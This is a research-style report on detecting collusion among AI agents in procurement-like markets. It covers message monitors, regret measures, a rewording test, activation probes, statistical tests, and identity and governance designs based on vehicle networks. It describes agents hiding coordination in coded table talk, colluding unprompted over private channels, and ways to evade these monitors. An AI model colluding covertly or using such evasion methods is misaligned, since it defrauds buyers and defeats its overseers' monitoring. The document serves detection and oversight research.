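An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a tender's messages can still examine the bids, how each agent reacts to particular messages, or the calculations inside the models. Researchers have built tests for each of these and usually compare them with message-only monitors, which here are language models that read the agents' messages and judge whether the agents are colluding.

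### How well message-only monitors do

Rose and colleagues tested such monitors on blackjack games. In 20 games, two of the four players were agents that secretly worked as a card-counting team. One kept track of the cards and used its table talk to tell the other when to bet high. Each pair invented its own code. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant that the partner should sit out the next hand. In another 20 games, all four players were honest.

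| Monitor | Colluding games flagged, of 20 | Honest games flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, looking for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, with a warning about card counting | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, with the warning and examples of card counting | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, looking for anything suspicious | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with a warning about card counting | 19 | 9 |
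| Claude Sonnet 5, with the warning and examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with examples of a different kind of collusion | 11 | 0 |

The weaker model missed nearly all of the collusion, and the stronger one, without guidance, flagged every game. When given examples of card counting, the stronger model made no mistakes, so the table talk did contain clues, unlike a perfect code, which no reader could detect. When given examples of the wrong kind of collusion, it caught only about half of the teams. This is a problem because an auditor rarely knows in advance what form the collusion will take.

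Colluding agents sometimes leave almost no evidence in their messages. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, staged 1,000 committee discussions in which some agents had secret instructions to steer the vote toward an option that the evidence didn't support. In 57% of them, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. Two AI monitors caught 10% and 25% of the attempts when their thresholds were set to allow false alarms in 1% of the discussions without collusion.

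The monitors did much better if they also saw the votes. A common measure of such detectors is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Both monitors had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote but 0.67 before it. A simple rule that looked for votes for the colluders' option reached 0.99. A high AUROC may therefore mean only that the monitor could see the outcome, so a fair test has to stop before the outcome.

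### Comparing the result with the best one possible

Messages matter less if an auditor can measure the harm from collusion directly. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a team's joint result falls short of the best the team could have achieved. The method suits agents that share a known goal, such as a company's own agents dividing up software jobs.

Let F(x) be the team's score when its members make the choices x. In the software task, the score rises with the number and priority of the jobs that the agents take on. It falls with their cost, and whenever two agents claim the same job. Let x\* be the best set of choices. If a group S makes the choices x_S and everyone else makes the choices x_R, the group is collusive to degree Δ when

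F(x\*) − F(x_S, x_R) ≥ Δ.

The left side is the team's *regret*. When nobody can calculate the best result, the researchers compare the team's result with that of the same kind of team working normally.

A careless team also has regret, so the auditor needs to know who bears it. An agent's own regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The *coalition advantage* is then

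average regret of the other agents − average regret of the suspected group.

Suppose four agents share out jobs, and the auditor suspects two of them. If the suspects have regrets of 1 and 3 and the other two have regrets of 6 and 10, the average regrets are 2 and 8, so the coalition advantage is 8 − 2 = 6. The suspects got nearly the best jobs available to them, unlike the other two.

Measuring only overall regret can miss collusion. In a simulated hospital, the researchers told some coalitions of agents to seek their own benefit. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage, while the hospital's overall regret stayed at its normal level. Only coalitions told to do damage, even if they harmed themselves, clearly raised overall regret.

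The main experiment tested whether ordinary agents would start colluding if they had the chance. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with those from the same tasks without the channel. In a second version, they also told the pair to maximize their own joint reward. Another model rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

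| | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pairs gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when given a private channel, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Even if the channel made no difference, 11 or more of the 19 models would show a gain in advantage about a third of the time. In the researchers' own statistical test, the average gain was 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so it was not reliable. The message rating did rise reliably, by about half a point, so there is stronger evidence that the channel changed what the agents wrote than that it changed what they did.

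Some agents planned to collude in their messages but often chose ordinary actions, a pattern the researchers call "collusion on paper". Agents built on Kimi-K2-Instruct gained little from colluding even when they could choose before everyone else, and they passed up better options that were open to them. A monitor that reads only messages would flag these agents although they had done little harm. Some pairs also gained an advantage while their messages looked harmless. Across the 19 models, the two measures were only weakly related, so neither can replace the other.

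Because the method examines results, it can detect collusion however the agents arranged it, including through shared incentives. But the auditor needs to know every action, the shared goal, each agent's rewards and, to calculate the coalition advantage, which agents to suspect. Testing every pair among 45 agents would require 990 comparisons, and some pairs would have a high advantage by chance.

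In the laptop tender, the city's goal could be to minimize its own cost. The regret would then be the $16,500 it overpaid, but the city could calculate that figure only if it knew what A and B could profitably charge.

### Rewording a message to see who reacts

A secret code is useful only if the partner responds to it. Denamganaï's Partner-Outsider Positive Listening (PoPLi) test is based on this. When software rewords a coded message without changing its ordinary meaning, the code is lost, so the partner should act differently, while an uninvolved agent in the same position should act as before.

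The uninvolved agent, or *outsider*, is a fresh copy of the partner's model. It gets the partner's role and the public history, but not the partner's private instructions, private messages or notes. The auditor compares the two by replaying recorded moments:

1. Take the exact prompt that the partner received when it read the speaker's message.
2. Run it several times and record how often the partner lowers, holds, raises or withdraws its price.
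3. Reword the message in the prompt and run it again.
4. Do the same with the outsider.

The difference between two sets of actions is their *total variation distance*,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where p(a) and q(a) are the shares of replies that choose action a. The distance is 0 if the two sets have the same shares and 1 if they have no action in common. If PL(L) is the average distance between listener L's actions before and after the rewording, then

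PoPLi = PL(partner) − PL(outsider).

A language model's replies vary even when the prompt stays the same, so the auditor also runs the original prompt a second time and subtracts the distance between the two original runs. Suppose the partner lowers its price in all five replies to the original message, but after the rewording lowers it in only one of five and holds it in the rest. The distance is 0.8. If the second run of the original gives four cuts and one hold, the distance due to chance is 0.2, which leaves 0.6. If the rewording changes the outsider's replies no more than chance does, the outsider's figure is 0 and PoPLi is 0.6.

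Denamganaï tested this in a simulated ten-round market with three sellers and three buyers. Seller A was the speaker and seller B its partner. A's messages were scripted, and in the markets with a code, the first letter of each message signaled to B whether to hold or lower its price. Each of the five conditions had ten markets and 40 replayed moments. Two monitors that saw only messages judged the same markets. One read only A's messages, and the other read those of all three sellers.

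| Condition | PoPLi (95% interval) | Flagged from A's messages | Flagged from all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, A states its intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
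| Code, and A states an intention | 0.48 when they agree, 0.53 when they conflict | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

PoPLi was high whenever there was a code and close to zero otherwise. The whole gap came from the partner, since rewording had no measurable effect on the outsider. When A stated its intention in plain words, the outsider reacted to the meaning, but PoPLi stayed near zero because rewording preserves that meaning.

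The monitor that read only A's messages flagged none of the 50 markets, even when A announced what it would do with its price. The other monitor flagged 44, including nine of the ten without planned collusion. It was least likely to flag the markets with only a code, and it never identified A and B as the pair. Some of its flags may have been justified, because the sellers with unscripted messages talked openly about price floors. If that talk kept prices up, it was collusion that the experiment had not planned.

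PoPLi can miss collusion in several ways. The most serious problem is a code based on the choice of subject, because rewording a message doesn't change its subject. If any remark about slow shipping meant that B should stand aside, the test would find nothing. Colluders who knew about the test could choose such a code.

The test also can't detect collusion through shared incentives, as the second row of the table shows. It rewords only the latest message, so it would miss a code that depends on earlier ones. If the two agents share a convention because they run on the same model, the outsider shares it too and the gap shrinks. Colluders who expected the test could authenticate their messages to each other, so that B's agent would recognize a reworded message as a fake and avoid revealing the collusion.

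The evidence so far comes from one model in one market, with a scripted speaker and a code that the experimenter supplied. It shows that the test can detect a simple code that a partner follows, but not how well the test would detect a code that agents had developed themselves.

An auditor can run the test without knowing the code or seeing inside the model, but needs the partner's recorded prompts and a way to rerun the same model. In the laptop tender, supplier B controls both.

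### Looking inside the models

While a language model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple program that learns to recognize a property, such as deception, from these numbers. Rose and colleagues used probes to look for collusion and built a set of tests, NARCBench, to see how well this works.

They trained each probe on agents that had instructions to collude and agents that did not. If z is an agent's list of activations on a standard scale, and d the direction that best separates the two groups, the agent's suspicion score is

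s = z · d.

The auditor then has to combine the scores of the whole group. One method takes the highest score. Another assumes that two of four agents collude, sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and computes

½(s₁ + s₂) − ½(s₃ + s₄).

If the four scores are 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0.0, the highest is 2.1 and the split is 1.9. If a sensitive topic raised all four to 2, the highest would still look suspicious but the split would be zero. Five such methods were tested, and none was best everywhere.

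The researchers trained the probes on 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, in which two of four agents secretly agreed to steer a vote. On committees in fields left out of a probe's training, the best methods reached an AUROC of 1.00 with every model. In a harder test, the researchers tried the same probes on six new kinds of work, including code review, stock analysis and news writing, and on the blackjack games. The table averages the five methods.

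| Model | Committees, best method | New kinds of work | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The blackjack result is impressive because the probes had no examples of hidden codes. The best message-only monitor, given similar training examples, caught 11 of 20 teams. But the probes were too unreliable to act on when tested on new kinds of work. The best method on Llama caught only 38% of the colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That figure is rough, because there were only 36 honest runs, and a single false alarm would make the rate nearly 3%.

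Results were also weaker for agents that nobody had told to collude. In one experiment, a software fault prevented two agents from sending each other enough information to check their work, but they sometimes approved it anyway. Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive, though an agent wrote down collusive reasoning in only two of them. The best of the five methods scored 0.73, and three did no better than chance. It is unclear whether the agents were doing each other a favor or just judging badly.

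A more basic problem is that every colluder in the NARCBench committees had received an instruction to collude, and no honest agent had, so the probe might have learned to recognize the instruction rather than the decision to follow it. To check, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused. A probe trained by the published method couldn't tell these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46), so it could flag agents that had refused to collude.

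They then trained a second probe, using the refusers as examples of honest agents. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the model's input, so it too had relied mostly on the instruction. For a third probe, they gave every agent the same prompt and let it choose whether to collude, so that only the decision differed. This probe still scored 0.73 without the instruction, so the decision does leave a trace in the activations. However, the best version caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

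A probe that detects instructions can be useful even when the auditor can't see them. If a delivery notice contained an order to keep prices high, planted by a stranger, a probe might show that supplier A's agent had read an instruction of that kind. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal directly into some agents, with no instruction in any prompt. Their instruction-detecting probe ranked these agents well above honest ones, with an AUROC of about 0.99. But at the alarm threshold from the earlier experiments, it flagged 21% to 28% of honest groups, so the auditor would have to set a new threshold.

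Agents may also learn to hide from probes. When the researchers warned all the agents about the monitor and told the colluders to evade it, the monitor caught 55% of attempts, down from 87%. False alarms also fell, and lowering the threshold restored much of the lost detection.

Only someone who runs the models can read their activations. A company can read its own agents' activations if it holds the models' weights. A provider can read the activations of models it rents to customers over the internet. If A and B rent from the same provider, that provider could examine both agents, which the city can't do. But A and B might object to a provider studying their bidding, and if they used different providers, neither provider would see the whole group.

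### Statistical tests from the outside

A procurement platform normally has access only to messages, bids, times and perhaps some tool use. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a method for this situation that looks for statistical signs of hidden coordination without trying to decode any message. The paper's results are placeholders for future experiments, so it describes how such a detector would work but provides no evidence that it does.

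The main measure is *mutual information*, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If X is what A's agent says and Y is what B's agent does, then

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Suppose A mentions slow shipping before 50 of 100 tenders. B bids too high to win in 40 of those 50 tenders, and in only 10 of the other 50. The mutual information is about 0.28 bits, out of the one bit needed to predict B's choice perfectly. If B had bid too high 25 times in each group, the mutual information would be zero. Unlike PoPLi, this measure can detect a code based on the choice of subject.

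An honest cause could produce the same number. If shipping really is slow in those months, B's costs may rise and lead it to bid higher. The auditor would need to compare only tenders with similar shipping conditions, which leaves less data.

A second measure asks whether a pattern depends on who the agents are. The auditor counts how often B bids high after A's remark, then shuffles the bidders' names at random and counts again many times. If g is the real count, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the shuffled counts, the result is

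z = (g − μ) / σ.

With a real count of 40, a shuffled average of 25 and a standard deviation of 5, z is 3, which chance alone would rarely produce. This reasoning assumes that honest bidders are interchangeable. But A and B can supply the laptops far more cheaply than C and D, so they might have a high z even if they competed fiercely.

The method also examines timing and tool use. B's agent might always submit seven minutes after A's when it means to lose, or look up the same products in an unusual order. Ghanem combines all these measures because a colluder that evades one may be caught by another.

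Last, the auditor decides how high a score must be to count as suspicious. The auditor runs the detector on cases known to be innocent and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them exceeds it. With 1,000 innocent tenders and a 1% limit, about ten would score above the threshold. The limit holds for future innocent tenders only if they resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

Tests of other detectors have shown this difficulty. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee votes and code review, a 1% threshold produced false alarms in 2.5% of cases in one direction and 4% in the other. A platform also can't assume that its old tenders were free of collusion. It could stage tenders with its own honest agents, but these may not behave like the suppliers' agents.

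Statistics on an agent's outward behaviour can also pick up differences other than collusion. Mohsin and Rahman trained a simple program on the length and number of an agent's messages, its place in the speaking order and the size of the committee. The program separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC was only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, when it had to separate colluders from agents that had received the instruction to collude and refused, which suggests it relied on little that was specific to collusion.

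All these measures need many repeated tenders, and colluders can respond by communicating less. Ghanem expects that below some rate of hidden communication, no such detector would do better than chance. Agents with long memories could also spread one instruction over several sessions, and Ghanem says current methods largely miss this. An earlier detector, Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025), also works from the outside, but according to Ghanem it covers a fixed family of codes and agents that use no tools.

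### Which tests rivals could use, and what they could prove

The table compares the tests by the forms of collusion they could detect. The entries for the statistical tests describe what each method is designed to do.

| Test | Open collusion | Private channel | Shared incentives | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message-only monitor | Yes, with misses and false alarms | Unreliable | No | All messages |
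| Regret and coalition advantage | If it affects results | If it affects results | If it affects results | All actions, the goal, every agent's rewards, a suspected group |
| PoPLi | No | If the code is in the wording | No | The partner's prompts and a way to rerun its model |
| Activation probe | If the agents had instructions | If the agents had instructions | Weak, mixed results | Activations of every agent |
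| Statistical tests | Possibly | Possibly, over many tenders | Possibly, but honest bids may look alike | Messages, bids and times, plus innocent cases |

Message-only monitors and statistical tests could run between rival organizations today, because they use only data the platform can already access. But they are the easiest to mislead, and their results are the hardest to interpret.

Regret is a poor measure for a market of rivals because the platform doesn't know their costs. The platform could still use it before admitting an agent, by running a staged tender. It would assign each agent its costs and could then calculate exactly how much the buyer overpaid. However, an agent that recognized that the tender was staged might behave better than it would in a real one.

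For PoPLi, the platform could require suppliers, as a condition of entry, to keep their agents' prompts and show them to an independent auditor on request. If supplier B deleted the code from its records before handing them over, the replayed agent would probably no longer make the bids that B submitted. When the unchanged prompts were rerun in Denamganaï's markets, the most common reply matched the recorded action in 84% of moments in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones. A much lower share for B would suggest that it had altered its records or supplied the wrong model.

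The platform could also try a version of the test without B's help, by rewording a random half of A's messages before delivery and checking whether B's bids responded to the rewording more than C's and D's did. This would need many tenders, because each gives only one bid from B, whereas an auditor can replay a recorded moment as often as needed. Denamganaï did not test this version.

A misbehavior report needs evidence that a third party can check. Of these tests, a PoPLi replay comes closest to providing evidence as simple as two signed positions that contradict each other. The auditor could submit the signed messages, the prompts, the reworded versions and the replies, and the authority could repeat the test on the same model. A large gap would show that B's agent responded to the wording of A's messages in a way that an outsider did not. B would then have to explain why its price depended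 on the first letter of a remark about the market, although the gap wouldn't show what the two suppliers had agreed.

The authority could also repeat a regret calculation if everyone accepted the figures behind it, but this would establish the loss and not its cause. It could recompute a statistical result just as easily from the platform's log, but the result would support only a suspicion, because slow shipping or lower costs might explain the pattern. A probe's score is weaker evidence, because outsiders can't recompute it without the model's activations and it may mean only that someone told the agent to collude. A message-only monitor's verdict is an opinion, but if the monitor identifies a signed offer to divide the contracts, that offer is itself evidence.

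Supplier D can't run the replay itself because it can't see B's prompts. If D reported A and B, the authority would have to order a replay.

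## Whether such a system could serve AI agents at scale

After one suspicious laptop tender, an authority could order a replay of supplier B's agent. If 10,000 agents bid in thousands of tenders a year, the authority would also have to issue their credentials, decide which agents to examine, handle false alarms and interpret messages from many industries. Someone would need the power to set rules for all the agents. Vehicle networks provide a good design for issuing credentials, but much less guidance on the other problems.

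### Issuing enough credentials

The 300 billion certificates a year planned for American vehicles come to about 1,000 per vehicle, or 9,500 per second on average. When Brecht and colleagues described the design, the largest PKI they knew of, run by the payment card industry, issued fewer than ten billion a year. The largest run by a government, for the US Defense Department's identity cards, issued under ten million. The projection of 300 billion is believable because each certificate can be issued independently, so many machines can share the work.

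Agents might need a similar number. If a billion agents each got a new certificate every day, they would use 365 billion a year. But an agent is easier to supply than a car because it is normally online when it works, so it can fetch a certificate when it needs one instead of storing a three-year supply.

The central organization may not cost much either. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the cost of setting up and managing the EU's credential system for vehicles at €6.26 million for 2017 to 2026. Those were early years of deployment, so a full-size system would cost more.

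Deciding who deserves a certificate is harder to automate. One approval can cover a radio model that a factory makes by the million, but companies configure their agents individually and change them often. Checking 10,000 agents for an hour each would take one person more than five years, and an agent might need another check whenever it gets a new tool. The authority could check only the company behind each agent, which would be far less work but would leave the agents themselves unexamined.

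### Choosing which agents to compare

A vehicle authority mostly judges senders one at a time, so twice as many cars means roughly twice as much work. Collusion involves at least two agents, and *n* agents form

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs. For 10,000 agents, that is 49,995,000 pairs, and doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples it. If the authority also wanted to examine every possible group of three, it would face about 167 billion groups.

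Whether 50 million pairs are too many depends on the test. A program that compared two bidding histories in a millisecond would get through all of them in about 14 hours on one computer. A test that reworded messages and reran an agent would cost about $150 million for all the pairs, if each pair took 300 runs of a language model at one cent each. The authority would therefore use a fast statistical test to select pairs for the expensive one, and colluders who passed the fast test would never undergo the second.

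Cars avoid much of this problem because only those within radio range of each other can exchange messages. An authority for agents could similarly compare only agents that bid in the same tender. A tender with four bidders has six pairs, so 5,000 such tenders have at most 30,000 pairs. This would cover suppliers A and B, which both bid in every laptop tender. It would miss two suppliers that had agreed to split the market, with one bidding only in the north and the other only in the south, because their agents would never appear in the same tender. To find them, the authority would have to look for companies that could have bid and didn't.

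Knowing who owns the agents would also help. If the 10,000 agents acted for 500 companies, the authority could combine each company's records and compare 124,750 pairs of companies.

### False alarms

As with vehicle detectors, most alarms will be false if misbehavior is rare. Suppose a market produces a million interactions between agents and one in 10,000 is collusive. A test that catches all 100 collusive interactions but also flags 1% of the innocent ones raises 10,099 alarms, of which 9,999 are false. The table shows how far the false-positive rate would have to fall.

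| Innocent interactions flagged | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 100 | 50% |

An authority can sometimes settle a vehicle case quickly by checking whether the car's signed messages contradict each other. To clear a supplier of collusion, the authority might need to examine the agent's prompts and the company's costs, and replay the agent's actions.

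If each alarm took an hour to check, 10,099 alarms would keep about six investigators busy for a year. A large market could afford that, so even a test with a 1% false-positive rate might be worth using to choose cases for investigation, although an alarm alone could not justify a fine.

Existing experiments are far too small to establish a false-alarm rate as low as 0.01%. In the blackjack games that Rose and colleagues staged, the best message-only monitor flagged none of 20 honest games. A monitor that wrongly flags 14% of honest games would still flag none of 20 about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, researchers would need about 30,000 honest cases without a single false alarm.

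The authority can do much better by combining evidence over time, because colluders usually meet more than once. Suppose the million interactions come from 50,000 pairs of agents that meet 20 times each, and five of those pairs always collude. Even if the test catches only 45% of collusive interactions and still flags 1% of innocent ones, an authority that investigates only pairs with at least four alarms will almost certainly catch all five colluding pairs and wrongly investigate only about two others.

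This calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random. But an honest pair may set off the test every time for the same reason, as suppliers A and B might because of their lower costs. Repeating the test can't correct that error, so the authority would need a different kind of evidence, such as a replay.

### Messages without a common meaning

A vehicle message has fixed fields, and the speed field means the same thing to every receiver, so software can check millions of messages with the same few equations. Even so, agreeing on what to look for has been slow. Henry (2019), in *Misbehavior Detection in V2X Communications*, noted that no complete list of reportable behavior existed. At the time, the American report format named only two types of report, one for implausible positions and one for warnings.

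Agents exchange free text, so someone has to decide what counts as, for example, discussing prices, and the answer may differ between the markets for laptops, freight and advertising. A language model can read a million messages, but another model might judge them differently. Phrasing also changes when suppliers update their agents, so a monitor that worked last year may raise more false alarms this year.

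Tool calls look more like vehicle messages because each has a name and a list of values, but their meaning depends on what the tool does. A tool called "reserve" might hold 400 laptops for a day on one platform, but on another it might only put them in a shopping basket that anyone else can empty. An auditor who applied the same rule to both logs would accuse an honest agent of promising goods it hadn't secured.

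One procurement platform could solve much of this by defining its own forms and tools. Doing the same in every market would require each industry to agree on a vocabulary. Strict forms would also remove some of the flexibility that makes agents useful. For example, two suppliers that wanted to propose an unusual but lawful joint delivery might find no field for it.

### How far V2X has been proved in use

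In January 2017, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, proposed requiring vehicle-to-vehicle radios in all new cars and other light vehicles. It withdrew the proposal in November 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Most organizations that commented supported a mandate, while most individuals who commented raised concerns about hacking, privacy or sensitivity to radio waves.

NHTSA withdrew the proposal mainly because of its radio technology, a wireless standard called DSRC. In 2020, the communications regulator opened 45 MHz of the band reserved for vehicles to other devices, left 30 MHz for transportation, and required a move to a newer, cellular-based standard. NHTSA decided that it couldn't reasonably revise the rule without significant new analysis, though it still saw "tremendous promise" in V2X. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence against the certificate system. But it ended the plan to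 equip most cars, and the warnings work only if most cars take part.

North America also had no common certificate policy as of July 2025, although several organizations had written their own and the Canadian government had sponsored a model policy that never became law. If two cars get certificates from providers whose root authorities don't trust each other, the cars can't trust each other's messages, even though both sets of certificates are valid. 5GAA concluded that commercial incentives alone had not produced agreement.

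Europe has made more progress, although its legislation failed. The European Commission adopted rules for V2X services in March 2019, but the European Parliament and the Council objected and the rules never took effect. Work on a replacement had reached a first workshop by June 2025, with a supporting study planned for 2026. Meanwhile, 16 member states and some other countries have coordinated through a platform called C-Roads, and the Commission reports that several countries now run operational services on common specifications. The EU also publishes a central list of trusted authorities. According to Traficom (2025), a Finnish study, deployment in Finland requires certificate services that conform to the EU system.

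A working PKI can still have weak institutions. The security researcher Q Misell examined Europe's system in the talk *All Cars Are Broadcasting* (2026). According to Laskov's summary, *Security analysis & insights into C-ITS standard* (2026), the architecture is sound but its implementation is not, and the weakest part is the organizations responsible for establishing trust.

There is much less evidence that authorities actually remove misbehaving vehicles. In 2019, Henry called misbehavior detection "relatively undeveloped" and wrote that nobody had defined how the American authority should analyze reports. He also pointed out that the design allows a car to be offline for up to three years, even though the car has to go online to send reports and learn about revocations. Five years later, 5GAA found that the systems being deployed still had no stated conditions for revocation. The Commission's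 2026 report gives no figures for revoked vehicles.

The European certificate policy originally deferred its requirements for misbehavior reporting, and it is unclear whether release 3.0, from May 2024, still does. A summary by ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for intelligent transport, places reporting procedures under the EU's separate security policy. Even if the procedures are now complete on paper, an authority may not be using them.

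None of these accounts describes a misbehavior authority that routinely revokes vehicles. Cars and roadside units exchange signed messages in real traffic, but the process for turning a report into a revocation exists mainly in designs, simulations and pilot projects. A system for AI agents modeled on V2X would depend on that process, the least tested part of V2X, to catch colluders.

### Who would govern the agents

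In the American vehicle design, a body called the SCMS Manager sets policy, including guidelines for reviewing reports and revocations fairly. Devices must pass tests before joining. By contrast, anyone who can pay for access to a language model can launch an agent in minutes, without passing a test or telling an authority.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much common governance the agents share. One organization may control every agent, several organizations may agree on rules for a shared environment, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. At each step, a deploying organization controls fewer of the safeguards. V2X and a procurement platform both belong to the middle setting, where a vehicle-style system would be easiest to reproduce.

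The three main candidates for issuing and policing agents' identities are a central issuer, the agents' owners (through decentralized identifiers), and the platforms where agents meet.

The case for a central issuer is that it could recognize companies across markets. If supplier A lost its right to bid on one platform, the issuer could recognize A's new agent on another, much as the registration authority recognizes a revoked car. It could also limit how many agents each company registers for a tender and handle all appeals in one place. The main objection is that it would hold too much power. A mistaken or corrupt issuer could exclude an honest company from every market at once, and a hacker who gained control of the issuer could exclude thousands. Brecht and colleagues list mass revocation of innocent devices among the attacks on their own system. An international issuer would also need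 the trust of rival governments, and even American certificate providers have not agreed on a policy for cars.

Decentralized identifiers need no such agreement. An agent's owner can create one without permission, use it on many platforms and keep it if a platform closes. No single organization can shut the owner out. These identifiers suit open environments, where nobody has the authority to appoint an issuer. But they don't stop an owner from registering many agents or bringing back a banned one. A platform can prevent this by demanding a credential from a trusted issuer, but then it has to choose the issuers, which decentralization was supposed to avoid.

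Platforms are the most practical choice for policing collusion. The procurement platform already controls who may bid, receives every bid and can suspend an agent immediately. It can define the message format and make suppliers keep their prompts for an auditor. This requires no new law or global standard. However, a platform sees only its own market, and it may profit from collusion. At a 2% fee, it would earn $1,830 on an honest laptop contract of $91,500 and $2,160 on the rigged one of $108,000. An independent auditor would therefore have to check the platform's decisions as well as the suppliers' bids.

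The proposals can be combined. A platform could handle evidence and sanctions, accept company identities from existing business registers, and share its list of banned companies with other platforms. This would avoid giving one issuer control over every agent. The platforms would still have to agree on what evidence justifies a ban, or one platform's mistake would spread to the others.

The law may not settle who is responsible either. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents. A platform could partly make up for this with contracts that hold each supplier responsible for whatever its agent signs.

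### The state of agent identity standards

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the standards for agent identity in April 2026 and found that none covers an agent's identity from enrollment to retirement. The table shows the state of the main efforts at that time.

| Organization | Work on agent identity | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), US | A concept paper with five focus areas | No guidance on implementation |
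| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | AIMS, a draft that combines existing standards and covers an agent's whole lifecycle | An individual submission with unfinished security sections |
| OpenID Foundation | Methods for showing that an agent acts on behalf of a user and for asking the user's approval | People can't approve requests as fast as agents make them |

A US government AI Agent Standards Initiative began in February 2026. Companies already sell products for issuing and checking agents' identities, but these use incompatible credential formats and different roots of trust. The American vehicle providers are in a similar situation. A supplier might hold a valid credential that half of its customers' platforms couldn't check.

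Under the OpenID approach, if 10,000 agents each asked for approval 20 times a day, and each request took a person ten seconds, the approvals would take about 556 hours a day, the full working time of some 70 people. Those people would probably start approving requests without reading them. A company could set limits in advance and ask for approval only above them, but then oversight would depend mostly on the limits.

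Better standards would help a platform establish which company an agent represents and what the agent is allowed to do, which would make linking and sanctions more reliable.

### An open platform without these safeguards

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that humans were only supposed to watch, opened in January 2026 and soon listed about 1.5 million agents. Within days, the security company Wiz examined it and found that anyone could read and change a database containing the agents' access tokens and private messages. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of learning about it.

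**Verified identity** was largely missing. Wiz found that the platform had no way to distinguish AI agents from humans running scripts and didn't limit how fast someone could register accounts. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, so agreement among 88 agents might have reflected one person's opinion. Grouping accounts by owner would also have cut the number of pairs to check for collusion from about 1.1 trillion to about 144 million.

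A large archive of posts can serve as a **complete log** only if changes to it can be detected. While the database was open, an outsider could alter existing posts, so an investigator could not have relied on them as evidence of what an agent had written. A hash tree would have exposed such changes if someone outside the platform had kept its root.

Reporting and sanctions would have worked poorly on Moltbook. Anyone with a leaked token could post as someone else's agent, so a report might have led the platform to punish that agent's owner instead of the impostor. An owner who was banned could register another account. For bans to work, Moltbook would first have needed to secure its tokens, verify owners and limit how many agents each owner could run.

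Carelessness about security explains some of this, and a procurement platform that handles public money would presumably take more care. But open registration also helped Moltbook grow quickly. If it had verified every owner and charged for each agent, it would have attracted fewer owners and agents, so platforms competing for users have a reason to delay these measures.
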